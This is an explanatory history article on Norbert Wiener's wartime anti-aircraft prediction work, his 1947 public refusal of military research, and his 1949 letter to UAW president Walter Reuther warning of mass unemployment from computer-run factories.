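# Norbert Wiener's refusal of military research and his 1949 letter to Walter Reuther

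## What had Wiener done for the military, and why did he stop?

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) was an American mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He spent much of the Second World War working on how to aim anti-aircraft guns. After the war he refused to do any more military research, and in January 1947 he published a letter turning down a missile engineer who had asked him for a wartime paper. In August 1949 he wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers (UAW), warning that computer-run factories would cause mass unemployment and offering the union his help. The ideas behind both letters go back to his war work.

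He was a mathematician with a long-standing interest in electrical engineering. According to Cyberneum's *From Cybernetics to AI*, he had a bachelor's degree at 14, a Harvard doctorate in mathematical logic at 18, and a post at MIT from 1919. There he produced some of the first mathematical models of Brownian motion, the random movement of particles suspended in a fluid, so he was used to describing irregular movement statistically. In September 1940, at the peak of the German air raids on Britain, he wrote to Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research, to volunteer. One of his early proposals was a fast electronic binary computer that would store data on magnetic tape. Wiener (1956) recalled in his memoir, *I Am a Mathematician*, that Bush thought it too far off to matter for the war. Wiener considered working on ciphers, decided he knew too little about how armies used them, and settled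 on anti-aircraft fire.

### The anti-aircraft predictor

A shell takes time to arrive, so a gunner who aims directly at a moving aircraft will miss it. Wiener compared the problem to shooting ducks on the wing. The simplest solution is to multiply the aircraft's velocity by the shell's time of flight and aim that far ahead.

Suppose a bomber flies at 240 miles an hour and a shell needs 20 seconds to reach it. The gun must then point about 2,350 yards, or a mile and a third, ahead of the bomber. In *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control*, one of his final reports on the project, Wiener (1942) dealt with flight times of 20 to 35 seconds and counted a burst within 40 yards as a hit. If the gunners misjudge the bomber's heading by one degree, the shell bursts 41 yards to one side, just outside Wiener's limit. If the pilot starts a gentle turn of one degree a second just as the gun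 fires, the bomber ends up some 400 yards from the predicted spot.

Existing predictors assumed that aircraft flew straight and smoothed out any deviations. Wiener wanted to predict more accurately from an aircraft's actual past path, even though the record of that path was noisy because trackers made errors and turbulence buffeted the aircraft. The National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), the US body that commissioned his wartime research, gave him a contract in December 1940, and he took on Julian Bigelow, a young engineer who had worked at IBM. Their first design followed smooth curves well but oscillated violently when the track turned a corner. After repeated attempts to fix this, Wiener came to suspect that it was impossible, because a device sensitive enough to be accurate on a smooth path would always overreact to a rough one.

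If accuracy and stability pull in opposite directions, the designer has to choose a compromise, and the right compromise depends on how aircraft usually fly. That made it a statistical problem. Wiener's solution started from the autocorrelation of a recorded flight, which is the average product of a measurement with the same measurement some seconds later. It shows how far the path at one moment is a guide to the path afterwards. From the autocorrelations he calculated a set of weights for a formula of this kind:

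predicted x(t + 20) = w₀·x(t) + w₁·x(t − 1) + … + w₁₀·x(t − 10)

Here x is one coordinate of the aircraft's position, t is the time in seconds, and the weights minimize the average squared error of prediction. The main rival, the "memory-point" method, was far cruder. It extended the line from the aircraft's position ten seconds earlier through its present position, which gives the prediction 3·x(t) − 2·x(t − 10).

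Wiener knew that squared error was a poor measure of whether shells would hit their targets. A shell that bursts a hundred yards from its target is as useless as one that bursts a mile away, but the squared error of the second is hundreds of times larger. He used the measure because he could do the mathematics with it, and he said so in his report.

The apparatus produced striking results in the laboratory. An operator chased a moving spot of light with a second spot, using a control that Bigelow had deliberately made to feel wrong, and the apparatus predicted where the operator's spot would go. *Datum for its Own Annihilation* (Mindell, 1996), a history of control engineering up to 1945, describes the demonstration that Wiener and Bigelow gave NDRC officials in July 1942. George Stibitz of Bell Telephone Laboratories felt as if the machine were reading his mind. Warren Weaver, who supervised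 the project, wondered whether it was "a useful miracle or a useless miracle."

Wiener's anti-aircraft predictor was useless, at least for heavy guns, which needed predictions twenty seconds ahead. Wiener estimated that the laboratory predictor could manage about half a second. The historian Peter Galison, who wrote the main scholarly study of this work in 1994, put it at a couple of seconds in a 2003 interview, *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison). Wiener tested his method on two real flights that the Army had tracked at Camp Davis in North Carolina. On the flight that had supplied the statistics, it scored 43 hits against 41 for the memory-point method. On the other flight, it scored 48 against 53. A revised version in January 1943, which used statistics from both flights, scored 72 hits in all against 77.

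Wiener concluded that his methods brought no practical improvement. He thought this was mainly because an aircraft has a good chance of changing course, on purpose or otherwise, in the twenty seconds before the shell arrives, and better arithmetic could do little about that. He also noted that two flights were too few to design from. A proper study would need dozens and probably hundreds, but he did not expect one to produce useful results in time for the war. The NDRC ended the project that same month.

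Mindell finds the decision a little odd, since Wiener's two contracts had cost only about $30,000. He wonders whether the committee disliked Wiener's politics or his disdain for secrecy, but he has no document to show it. The hit counts seem enough to explain the decision. Bigelow had reached the same verdict by November 1942 and doubted that Wiener could admit it, but Wiener did so in writing within a month.

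### The "yellow peril"

The theory was much more successful than the machine. In February 1942 the NDRC issued Wiener's report *The Extrapolation, Interpolation, and Smoothing of Stationary Time Series* for restricted circulation. Its readers called it the "yellow peril," after its yellow cover and difficult mathematics. A time series is a sequence of measurements taken over time, and it is stationary if its statistical properties stay the same. Wiener wrote about such series in general and, as Mindell notes, had economic as well as engineering questions in mind. Engineers could also use the same mathematics to find the best way to separate a message from noise, a pressing problem in radar. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, credited the work with "the first clear-cut formulation of communication theory as a statistical problem," as quoted in History of Information's *Norbert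 Weiner Formulates Communication Theory as a Statistical Problem*.

The report's contribution to shooting down aircraft is less clear. Wiener remembered designers of anti-aircraft systems using it "very freely" during the war. Mindell is more cautious. He says that several NDRC researchers took it up, but that MIT's own Servomechanisms Laboratory did not use the ideas in its designs for most of the war. He places the report's main influence after 1945, in work on estimation and control that was often closely tied to weapons. The missile engineer wanted this report, and his request prompted the letter of January 1947. The work went on public sale in 1949, when the Technology Press and Wiley published it. Kakutani (1950), in *Book Review*, listed it at 163 pages and four dollars.

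### Feedback and cybernetics

The project also changed how Wiener thought about people. Feedback means measuring the result of an action and using the measurement to correct the next one. A servomechanism uses feedback to hold a machine at a commanded position, speed or other value. In Wiener's example, a ship's gun turret, the mechanism compares where the gun points with where it should point, and uses the difference to control the power that turns the turret. The turret then responds in much the same way whether its grease is cold and sticky or warm and thin. But if the designer amplifies the correction too much, the turret overshoots, corrects too far the other way, and swings more and more wildly.

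Wiener and Bigelow noticed that pilots and gunners also steer by watching their errors and reducing them. They reasoned that if human control worked by feedback, it should break down in the same way. So they asked Arturo Rosenblueth, a physiologist at Harvard, whether there was a disorder in which a patient's hand is steady at rest but swings wider and wider as he reaches for a glass of water. Rosenblueth recognized this as intention tremor, which physicians very often traced to the cerebellum, the part of the brain that organizes muscular movement. Wiener built cybernetics on parallels like this, and in 1948 he named the subject after the Greek word for a steersman.

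Others had seen the operator as part of the loop before Wiener did. Mindell quotes a letter of May 1941 in which the engineer Harold Hazen urged Weaver to study "the human being as a servo," a year before Wiener first put the idea on paper, and the NDRC was paying psychologists to do so by the time Wiener toured its research sites. Wiener generalized the idea. In Galison's account, he started with the enemy pilot, whom nobody on the ground could question, and modeled him purely from the outside, as a machine with inputs and outputs. He then treated the Allied gunner the same way, and after that human purpose in general (Najafi and Galison). The general idea also had uses well beyond gunnery, and by his own account Wiener was already worrying about automatic factories in the fall of 1944.

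### The break after Hiroshima

Wiener had no part in the atomic bomb. The chemist Harold Urey had once asked him for help with separating uranium isotopes, but Wiener showed little enthusiasm and heard nothing more about it. When the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945, he was glad that the war would end without an invasion of Japan, but deeply uneasy about everything else.

Wiener thought that earlier wars had needed the sustained effort of whole peoples, but that a few thousand people could now threaten millions with destruction at little immediate risk to themselves. He expected every rival of the United States to feel bound to build an atomic bomb too. He also suspected that the officials in charge had wanted to use the bomb partly because they would otherwise have had to explain to Congress where billions of dollars had gone, and he wondered whether they would have dropped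 it on a white enemy. He had also hated the secrecy throughout the war. A colleague had classified Wiener's first ideas on prediction as soon as he heard them, and Wiener had found that the Benzedrine he took to get through the work made him too talkative to be trusted with a secret. He had put up with the secrecy as a temporary measure, but now he expected it to be permanent.

He published these reflections eleven years later, and his memory for dates was poor; in the same chapter he places the missile letter before Hiroshima. Two letters he wrote in October 1945, which the historian Noble quotes in *Forces of Production* (2011), are blunter and better evidence of his state of mind. In one, addressed to his friend Giorgio de Santillana, Wiener discussed the chances of another world war and said he had no intention of letting anyone use his services in it. He had also seriously considered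 giving up productive science, because he knew no way to publish "without letting my inventions go to the wrong hands."

The second of these thoughts goes much further than the first, because a scientist who keeps out of a war by declining contracts still cannot choose who reads his published theorems. Wiener had already learned from the yellow-bound report how general his theorems were. On that reasoning, the only safe course was to stop producing them. That same month he drafted a letter to MIT's president saying he meant to resign and "to leave scientific work completely and finally." According to Noble, he never sent it.

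The unsent letter is evidence of how he felt that autumn, but he did not act on it. He stayed at MIT and kept publishing. He later explained that his ideas "belonged to the times rather than to myself." He thought that if he suppressed them, others would arrive at them anyway and might say less about the dangers (Wiener). He decided to speak about those dangers as publicly as he could and to do no military work himself. Much of his later research was medical, including work on artificial limbs.

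MIT was an awkward place to take such a stand. Before the war, Wiener told an audience at Wabash College, American science had largely meant individual scholars who worked alone and shared their results freely. Radar and the bomb then drew in every available young man, many of them not yet able to work independently (Time's *The Danger of Importance*). Galison puts the cost of radar alone at about two billion dollars. Much of that research took place at MIT, where military money continued to pay for science after the war. Noble writes that MIT came to receive over 90 percent of its research support from the Department of Defense. He gives no year, and no other source here confirms the figure, but it must date from the late 1940s or later because the department did not exist before then.

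A younger engineer who refused military work in such a place would have had few other ways to pay for his research. Wiener's fame gave him job security, and he had civilian funding. The Rockefeller Foundation backed a five-year program under which he spent half of every other year in Mexico, working with Rosenblueth on the heart and the nervous system. Warren Weaver, one of the two foundation officers who approved the program, had returned to his peacetime job there after supervising the predictor project.

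## What did Wiener refuse in 1947, and what did he think scientists owe the public?

In 1946 an engineer working on guided missiles at an aircraft company wrote to Wiener for a copy of the yellow-bound report, which was out of print. Wiener (1947) refused in *A Scientist Rebels*, an open letter in the January issue of *The Atlantic Monthly*. The magazine did not name the engineer. *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics* (Triclot, 2006) places him at Boeing. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb* attributes the request to the Air Force, but the editor's note above the letter describes the man as a research scientist at a great aircraft corporation.

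Wiener had not intended his reply as a manifesto when he showed it to a colleague with a flair for journalism, who suggested sending it to the *Atlantic*. Wiener later admitted that he might have hesitated if he had seen that he was committing himself deeply and his colleague was not committing himself to anything.

### The argument of the letter

Wiener began by pointing out that the paper belonged to a government organization, so the engineer was free to ask for it there. But since the engineer had asked him, Wiener felt he had to decide for himself whether to help.

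Scholars had long given scientific information to anyone who seriously wanted it. Wiener argued that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki nobody could assume that this was innocent, and that anyone sharing information that might help destroy a city had to consider who was asking for it.

Wiener then attacked military secrecy, even though his preceding argument sounds like a case for secrecy. During the war, the armed services had restricted what scientists could tell each other, even when they were working on the same project. If this continued in peacetime, he wrote, it would lead to "the total irresponsibility of the scientist" and eventually to the death of science. He explained why in his memoir, not in the letter. Government laboratories deliberately divided up problems until nobody could be fully aware of what his own work was for, and a scientist in that position cannot take responsibility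 for the result.

Wiener accepted that there should be limits on information, but he cared about who set them. He conceded that it might seem high-handed to censor his own ideas, but he refused to accept "a censorship in which I do not participate."

He then drew two lessons from the atomic bomb. Scientists had ended up giving unlimited power to the people they least trusted with it, and anyone who spread information about a weapon made it "practically certain" that somebody would use it. The second claim is too strong. Germany had poison gas but did not use it against cities, as Wiener himself wrote in his memoir.

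Wiener described the controlled missile as a still imperfect supplement to the atomic bomb and to germ warfare. He thought that its only practical use was to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, that it would not protect a single American civilian, and that owning it would make the military more arrogant. Since he did not want to take part in bombing or poisoning defenseless people, he had to be careful about whom he shared his ideas with.

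At the end of the letter, Wiener refused to provide the wartime report. He admitted that this was only a protest "pro forma," because the engineer could get the report elsewhere with enough effort, but he was glad that it was hard to find, since this gave him the chance to raise the moral issue. He also made a more serious pledge, writing that he did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists." Triclot writes that Wiener "swears" to this, although "expect" is a weaker word.

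He did not keep the pledge literally. At about this time he lectured at Princeton on prediction theory, which he knew could have military uses. He counted on his abstract presentation and his colleagues' "natural inertia" to keep anyone from using it quickly. He published *Cybernetics* in 1948, and the report itself went on public sale in 1949. He did keep refusing to take part in military research, as Noble confirms, which was a narrower and more practical promise.

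### The Harvard symposium

Publishing the letter soon forced him to make a decision. A former MIT colleague, who had gone back to the University of California, had been proposing Wiener as head of a computing project there or as a consultant. The project would come under the Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, but Wiener expected the military to monopolize its facilities for years. With the letter in mind, he said no. He also objected to the secrecy, the police inquiries into his opinions and the administrative duties, and he admitted that he would probably have refused anyway.

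Wiener had already agreed to speak at a symposium on large calculating machines at Harvard in January 1947, which the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance was co-sponsoring. He felt that he could not turn down one military connection and accept another, so about two weeks beforehand he asked the organizer, the computer pioneer Howard Aiken, to release him. Wiener understood that there was time to take his name off the list of speakers, but Aiken crossed it out on the printed programs, which went to the press as well as the participants. When reporters asked Wiener whether his withdrawal had anything to do with the *Atlantic* letter, he said that it had. They then went to Aiken, who assumed that Wiener had plotted to turn the symposium into a scandal.

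This is Wiener's version, which he published nine years later. Either way, the press coverage made him famous. The encyclopedia entry *Wiener, Norbert* traces his reputation to newspaper reports of the two refusals. In a 2005 review of a Wiener biography in The New York Review of Books, the physicist Freeman Dyson wrote that the letter made Wiener as famous at fifty-two as he had been as a child prodigy.

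The symposium went ahead without Wiener. The official account, *A Symposium of Large Scale Digital Calculating Machinery* (1947), lists 336 participants, including more than twenty from MIT. Julian Bigelow, Wiener's partner on the predictor, attended as chief engineer of a computer project at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Visitors saw a preview of the Mark II calculator, which Harvard was building for a naval proving ground. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Symposium of Calculator Experts Opens New Computator Laboratory*, a rear admiral promised on the first day to make the Navy's calculators available to all scientists. The program also covered secrecy, in a talk by an MIT engineer on the last day called "Publication, classification, and patents."

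By refusing military research, Wiener lost his place in a field he had helped start. He had proposed an electronic computer in 1940, but most of the money for computer research now came from military or related agencies. Triclot gives this as his reason for leaving the field and working on artificial limbs instead. Noble describes the change as an attempt to turn swords into plowshares.

### Secrecy and the science factory

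Wiener continued his argument in the August 1947 *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* with "The Armed Services Are Not Fit Almoners for Research." An almoner distributes charity, and Wiener meant that the military should not hand out money for science. In the same issue, Ridenour and Einstein (1947) discussed the question in *Military support of American science, a danger?* Wiener followed up in the *Bulletin* in 1948 with "A Rebellious Scientist After Two Years," and in 1958 he published "Science: The Megabuck Era" in *The New Republic*. According to Triclot, Wiener complained that in "Megabuck Science" great administrators ran a "science factory," where they split up the work and kept the workers apart to protect military secrecy.

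Wiener had a practical argument against relying on secrets as well as a moral one. In his memoir he pointed out that armies in the field use ciphers meant to last from an hour to perhaps a year, but never forever, because an enemy with enough reason to break a cipher will eventually do so. Rivals had more reason to uncover the secret of the atomic bomb than any other. Wiener accepted that the United States had to defend itself against spies, but he thought secrecy could only delay rivals and was unrealistic as the country's main protection.

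Wiener also believed that secrecy was making science worse. In the talk at Wabash College that Time reported, he said that administrators divided research into small pieces and often discouraged scientists from being curious about the larger problem. In his view, a scientist's standing depended on how much money he spent, and secrecy kept others from checking whether he spent it well. Wiener wrote in his memoir that if a new theory as important as Einstein's appeared as a government report from one of the giant laboratories, he doubted anybody would have the patience to find it among all the fifth-rate reports.

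He also thought that armies and companies were too impatient to pay for basic science. Industry was only beginning to use some ideas that went back to Leibniz, about 250 years earlier, and no department that urgently needed new weapons could plan that far ahead. He wanted universities and foundations to look after science instead, because they expected to exist for that long.

Wiener's own career complicates this, because his most useful mathematics of the 1940s and the beginnings of cybernetics came out of a military contract with a specific purpose. In his defense, he was already in his mid-forties when he took that contract and had the confidence to turn a gunnery problem into a general theory. He was mainly worried about young scientists, who might never get the time to develop their own ideas. He conceded that large laboratories had "a limited case" and that his dislike of them might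 be partly due to temperament.

Wiener's temperament clearly played some part in his refusal. Before he refused any military work, he had resigned from the National Academy of Sciences, the country's most prestigious scientific body. Noble quotes his complaint about "its official power and exclusiveness" and its tendency to stifle independent research. Wiener disliked taking orders from powerful institutions long before the atomic bomb existed. This suggests that refusing was easier for him than it would have been for a more sociable man, though it does not make his reasons in 1947 insincere.

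### Objections to the refusal

James Fenwick discussed the letter over two issues of *Labor Action*, a Trotskyist weekly, in the spring of 1947. In the first part, *Pure Science* (Fenwick, 1947), he praised Wiener as honest and courageous. A week later he criticized the letter's argument in detail.

Fenwick noted that the refusal was of limited use, as Wiener himself recognized. This was true of the wartime report, but Wiener wanted to make a point in public. Fenwick's better argument against the pledge was that nobody can tell which discoveries will become militarily useful, so a scientist who begins to suppress dangerous results has no obvious place to stop. Prediction theory, for example, has both civilian and military uses, and Wiener never found a rule for separating the two. He eventually gave up on suppressing his ideas, which brought him close to Fenwick's position on this point.

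Fenwick also asked how anyone could object to missiles while condoning the bombing of whole cities in "normal" warfare. The question was unfair, since in his letter Wiener rejected the bombing of defenseless people in general and never exempted ordinary bombs. He later agreed that the kind of bomb made little difference to the people it killed. The new weapons alarmed him because so few people were needed to use them.

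His claim that missiles could only kill civilians is harder to defend. Wiener had spent two years working on how to shoot down bombers, and a missile that can follow an aircraft's turns is an obvious solution to the problem he had failed to solve. In 1946 Boeing was developing an anti-aircraft missile, the Ground-to-Air Pilotless Aircraft. If Triclot is right about the company, the engineer may have wanted the report for the same purpose Wiener had written it for. By the mid-1950s the Army was placing anti-aircraft missiles around American cities.

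Wiener could have replied that a defense against atomic bombers has to stop nearly all of them, and that a scientist who helps with one kind of missile cannot prevent the military from using his work in another. Both points are reasonable, but they suggest only that a scientist cannot count on his work being used for defense. In the letter, Wiener made the stronger claim that it has no defensive use.

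Fenwick also thought Wiener was wrong to blame the military for the bomb, since scientists had brought the idea to the government and Einstein had helped start the campaign. But Wiener also held scientists responsible. He wrote in the letter that they had put the power into other people's hands, and in his memoir he was scathing about the "gadgeteer" who simply wants to see the wheels go round.

Others doubted that scientists had any business making such decisions. Kirtley Mather, a Harvard geologist, complained in remarks published by Suffolk University as *Prof. Kirtley F. Mather, February 19, 1950* that there was nothing to gain if American scientists "suddenly decide they are master politicians" while Soviet scientists prepared to destroy the country. Wiener had a good answer to the objection about politics, but not to the one about the Soviet threat. He withheld only his own help, as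 a conscientious objector does, and the government owned the report and could still give it to the engineer. He wrote that he would have loved to accept the policymakers' wisdom, but had no reason to think that their judgment on the larger issues was better than his. He sent the letter to other scientists so that they could make "their own independent decisions." If enough of them had refused, they would have had a veto that no voter had given them, but Wiener did not have one by himself.

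Wiener had much less to say about the Soviet Union. "A Scientist Rebels" does not mention it, and offers no answer to readers who thought the Soviets would build missiles anyway. In his memoir he compared the Soviet government's conspiratorial character to that of the Nazis, so he was not naive about it. He supported an international agreement on atomic weapons but never explained what the United States should do if it could not get one.

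Wiener refused military work himself, but he did not ask his friends or his university to do the same. He stayed at MIT, which depended on such work. A contributor to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) recalled that contracts paid about half the cost of running it. Wiener warmly thanked MIT's administrators for protecting his freedom. Dyson notes that he also recommended Bigelow to John von Neumann, the mathematician in charge of the Princeton computer, who was willing to accept government funds when Wiener was not. Dyson objects to an earlier biography by the historian Steve Heims for turning Wiener and von Neumann into a good genius and an evil one, when they respected each other to the end.

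### Did other scientists follow him?

Many scientists shared his worries, and some had expressed them earlier. The Harvard Crimson's *Savants Seek International Atom Control* (1945) reported a statement in which 515 Harvard and MIT scientists who had done war research called for international control of atomic energy and warned of the dangers of secrecy and an arms race. Triclot finds Wiener's position on the arms race "not very original" and close to that of the Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the atomic bomb project had helped to found. But Wiener also refused to do military research, which was a much harder step than signing a statement.

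Some scientists did refuse. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a small group joined a pacifist Society for Social Responsibility in 1950. In the same remarks criticizing them, Mather said that some American scientists had taken an informal vow against any research whose basic purpose was destruction, and that the Atomic Energy Commission was finding it extremely difficult to recruit scientists for the hydrogen bomb. He gave no numbers and did not say that any of these scientists had Wiener in mind. Many physicists had their own reasons to dislike the hydrogen bomb, but enough of them joined the project for the United States to test one in November 1952.

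Money is the most likely reason so few refused. The physicist Philip Morrison, quoted by the Los Alamos Study Group, said in October 1946 that the armed services had supported half of the papers at a recent physics meeting, and that some schools got 90 percent of their research support from the Navy. *Arms and the Man*, in Dissent, argued that if large numbers of scientists refused military work, they would have to leave science because there were not enough civilian jobs. Even Lee DuBridge, who had run MIT's wartime radar laboratory, worried in *The American Scientist* (1955) that although university science had escaped most of its old poverty, its independence was "still in the balance."

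Wiener's fame gave him little authority with his colleagues on social questions. Heims spent several years asking mathematicians and scientists about him, and IEEE Technology and Society Magazine's *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery* (2017) quotes the answer he called typical, that Wiener was a great mathematician but an eccentric, and they could not take him seriously when he talked about society. Noble adds that some colleagues saw Wiener's social writings as a sign of approaching senility, though he was in his early fifties when he wrote the letter.

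## What did Wiener ask of Walter Reuther in 1949, and what came of it?

In 1949 Walter Reuther was president of a union with roughly a million members, most of them in car factories. He had been a tool and die maker, a skilled worker who made cutting tools and molds for other machines, so he knew firsthand how new equipment could change a factory job. He also liked large plans, and in 1940 he had proposed using idle capacity in the car plants to build 500 military aircraft a day. Wiener had been trying for some time to interest union officials in the automatic factory, and Reuther seemed a better prospect than the others.

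### The warning in *Cybernetics*

Wiener had described the problem in the introduction to his 1948 book *Cybernetics*. Triclot notes that before the end of the war, Wiener had realized that a computer could process any kind of information, not just perform scientific calculations. If engineers connected it to instruments and motors, it could run a factory. Wiener compared this to the first industrial revolution, when machines took over work that needed muscle. No laborer with a pick and shovel could live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. He expected the new machines to similarly undercut people whose jobs consisted of simple, routine decisions.

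Wiener saw "unbounded possibilities for good and evil" in automation, according to the entry *Wiener, Norbert*. Machines might free people from degrading work, but he feared that companies would judge them only by the money they saved. His answer was "a society based on human values other than buying or selling," a line that opens Adamson's *The socialism of Norbert Wiener*. He said this would take planning and struggle, but not what kind. Adamson, who admires his radicalism, concedes that Wiener avoided political labels.

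Wiener thought this left the founders of cybernetics in an uncomfortable moral position. They could not suppress the new techniques, and trying to would only leave the work to the most irresponsible engineers. The best they could do was to help a large public understand where the work was heading, and to keep their own research as far as possible from war and exploitation. Some of his colleagues hoped that a better understanding of people and society would outweigh the harm, but Wiener called this a very slight hope.

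According to Noble, Wiener had sympathized with the labor movement since his youth, when he reported on the textile strikes in Lawrence, Massachusetts. He wrote in *Cybernetics* that he had spoken to one or two senior people in the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), the federation to which the UAW belonged, who listened sympathetically but could not take the matter further. He also warned an official of the typographers' union that machines would take over the trade within a generation. The official more or less ignored him, though Adamson points out that the prediction came true. Wiener later complained that such officials came "too directly from the workbench" and were too busy with immediate problems to think about the future of their craft.

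Noble describes these attempts as if they all took place in 1949, shortly before the letter to Reuther. At least some were earlier, since Wiener had already reported on them in *Cybernetics*.

### The General Electric requests

In the spring of 1949 Philip Alger, from General Electric's industrial controls department in Schenectady, New York, visited Wiener to get advice on servomechanisms and invite him to give a talk. Wiener refused. In May Edward Lynch, from the company's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, asked him to lecture to control engineers there, and Wiener refused again (Noble).

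These refusals went further than the one in 1947, when he turned down a missile engineer. General Electric was asking about industrial equipment, which had many harmless uses. But Wiener expected companies to buy any new tool that promised a quick profit, whatever damage it did in the long run, and he did not want to help them.

The company could manage without him. Noble describes how Lowell Holmes, an engineer at General Electric in Schenectady, worked on automatic control of machine tools after reading "Machines Without Men," a 1946 article by Eric Leaver and J. J. Brown in the business magazine *Fortune*. Leaver and Brown urged managers to build automatic factories and said that more than ten thousand American manufacturers were already making the kinds of devices needed. They admitted that "waves of temporary unemployment" might follow, and proposed retraining, higher wages and a working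 week of two or three days as remedies.

By 1949, managers had been able to read about the automatic factory for three years, and Wiener decided that workers should hear about it too.

### The letter of 13 August

Wiener wrote to Reuther from South Tamworth, New Hampshire. In *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (Wiener, 1949), he introduced himself as an MIT professor and the author of *Cybernetics*. He said a leading industrial corporation had asked him whether it should start making servomechanisms. He did not name the corporation, but the description fits General Electric. He then told Reuther what he would have advised the company to build.

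The main part was a small, inexpensive, high-speed computer. Photoelectric cells, thermometers and other instruments would feed it numbers, and it would send out numbers that set shafts and other equipment in motion. Further sensors would provide feedback by reporting the position of the shafts to the computer.

Suppose the task is to bolt a wheel onto a car. Photoelectric cells locate the hub and send its position to the computer. The hub has stopped half an inch to the left of its usual place, so the computer signals a motor to move a power wrench half an inch to the left. Because of friction, the wrench moves only three-eighths of an inch. A sensor measures this movement, and the computer calculates the remaining eighth of an inch and sends another signal.

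Once the wrench is in position, it turns the bolt while a gauge measures the resistance. If the resistance jumps after half a turn, the bolt has gone in crooked, so the computer backs it out and tries again. If the resistance rises steadily to the right level, the computer stops the motor, and the next car moves up.

Wiener was describing the replacement of labor "on the level not of energy, but of judgment." A power wrench already spared the worker the effort of turning the bolt, but somebody still had to see where the hub was and feel when the bolt had gone in badly. The computer would do this too.

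The design was also flexible. In Detroit at the time, automation often meant only mechanical devices that moved parts from one machine to the next. Manufacturers made machine tools run by themselves by building a fixed series of movements into them. Noble explains that retooling such a machine for a new product was so expensive that it paid only for long production runs. With Wiener's machine, a factory would need only a new set of instructions. He called writing these instructions "taping" the machine, after the tape that held a computer's program, and recognized that it was highly skilled work. The computer could be the same in every factory, so manufacturers could mass-produce it.

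Wiener thought this would lead to "the factory without employees," such as an automatic car assembly line. Under the existing industrial system, he wrote, the resulting unemployment could "only be disastrous." He guessed the crisis would come in ten to twenty years, or in as little as two if a war sped up the work.

### What he offered Reuther

Wiener first asked Reuther to take the threat seriously enough to work out a policy. He thought it would not be foolish for the union to "steal a march upon the existing industrial corporations" by taking part in producing the machines and directing the profits to an organization working for the benefit of labor. Alternatively, Reuther might decide the ideas should be suppressed completely. Wiener promised to support him loyally in either case and asked for nothing in return.

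Wiener's offer to suppress his ideas was odd, because he had called suppression impossible in *Cybernetics* the year before. In the same paragraph as the offer, he warned Reuther that his silence would not stop others from speaking, because the ideas were "very much in the air." Perhaps he felt that the choice belonged to the people whose jobs were at risk. But he had little left to suppress, since he had already described a computer with photoelectric cells for eyes and motors for muscles in a published book.

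If Reuther was not interested, Wiener would be in "a very difficult position." He did not want to help in "selling labor down the river," but if he stayed out of it, the ideas would probably go to people less friendly to the unions. He argued that any workers who compete with slaves have to accept the conditions of slaves, whether those slaves are people or machines. If a machine can do a job for fifty cents an hour, an employer has no reason to pay a person more for the same work, however little that buys.

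In that case he would probably look for a company with an honest and liberal labor policy and give his ideas to it. He admitted that he knew of no company both honest enough to be trusted with the machines and strong enough to keep control of them.

The union had the same problem. Wiener trusted its leaders, but the union had no factories to build computers, and he had no secret to give it that would keep competitors away. If the method was as obvious as he said, the union could hope for a short head start at most. Wiener left these practical questions for later. He offered to send Reuther chapters from his next book, *The Human Use of Human Beings*, and to explain his technical and social ideas in more detail.

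### Reuther's reply and the joint council

Reuther replied by telegram on 17 August, four days after the date on Wiener's letter. Noble (1995) prints the telegram in *Progress without People*. Reuther wrote that he was "deeply interested" and asked whether Wiener could come to Detroit once the union had finished negotiating with the Ford Motor Company. The main issue at Ford was pensions, and by September the union was threatening to end its contract if the company would not negotiate.

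Wiener and Reuther corresponded for a few years, and the Reuther Library in Detroit holds copies of their letters about labor and automated manufacturing. Triclot writes that Wiener met union leaders or managers several times, and that he and Reuther considered setting up a permanent joint council of scientists and trade unionists to deal with technological change. This was a more modest idea than a union-owned machine business, since a council could advise workers without building or selling anything. It came to nothing, for various reasons that Triclot does not specify.

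More than seven years after the telegram, Reuther was still hoping for something like the council. In a speech to a conference on labor and science, he hoped to create "some formal mechanism" to bring the two closer together, because scientists and educators were increasingly shaping the world in which everyone would live. He spoke at the start of a new Congress, as president of the Industrial Union Department of the AFL-CIO, the federation that succeeded the CIO. The department dates from December 1955, so he gave the speech in January 1957 at the earliest.

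By then Wiener had also written to Reuther about the Korean War, which began in June 1950. In a letter that Noble quotes in *Forces of Production*, he warned that preparing for war would slow social progress or even reverse it. He thought some businessmen and military men would welcome this "with sardonic glee," as a chance to get rid of the unions and all limits on private profit. He wrote that the trend "may easily be turned into fascism."

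In 1949 Wiener feared that war would speed up automation by taking workers away from the factories. Later he also feared that it would weaken the unions just when workers would need them most. These fears connected the two causes for which he had refused work. The second fear looks exaggerated for the UAW, which signed a five-year contract with General Motors in 1950 and won large gains from Ford in 1955.

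### Why the union bargained instead

Reuther took automation seriously but dealt with it differently. The UAW generally accepted new machinery and bargained for a share of the gains. In 1948 General Motors had agreed to adjust wages to the cost of living and to raise them by another three cents an hour each year, as the workers' share of rising productivity. The company still owned the machines and decided which ones to buy.

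In the 1950s the union also tried to protect members who lost their jobs. Reuther argued that a guaranteed wage would give displaced workers time to retrain or move without leaving their families to bear the cost. In 1955 Ford agreed to a limited version, topping up laid-off workers' unemployment pay for up to 26 weeks. That October Reuther testified at a congressional inquiry into automation. The inquiry's report, *Automation and Technological Change*, lists him alongside the Secretary of Labor and the presidents of companies including Studebaker-Packard and Sylvania.

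In public Reuther could sound much like Wiener. Time's *AUTOMATION* quotes his warning about drifting aimlessly into "mass unemployment and catastrophic depression." The next day Benjamin Fairless, the chairman of U.S. Steel, called such fears "just plain silly." He pointed out that the number of telephone operators had risen by 79 percent between 1940 and 1950, even though more callers were dialing for themselves. The example was weaker than he thought, because the number of telephones in the United States roughly doubled in those years, leaving fewer operators per telephone by the end of the decade. Growing demand had created jobs faster than dialing removed them, but it was not guaranteed to keep doing so.

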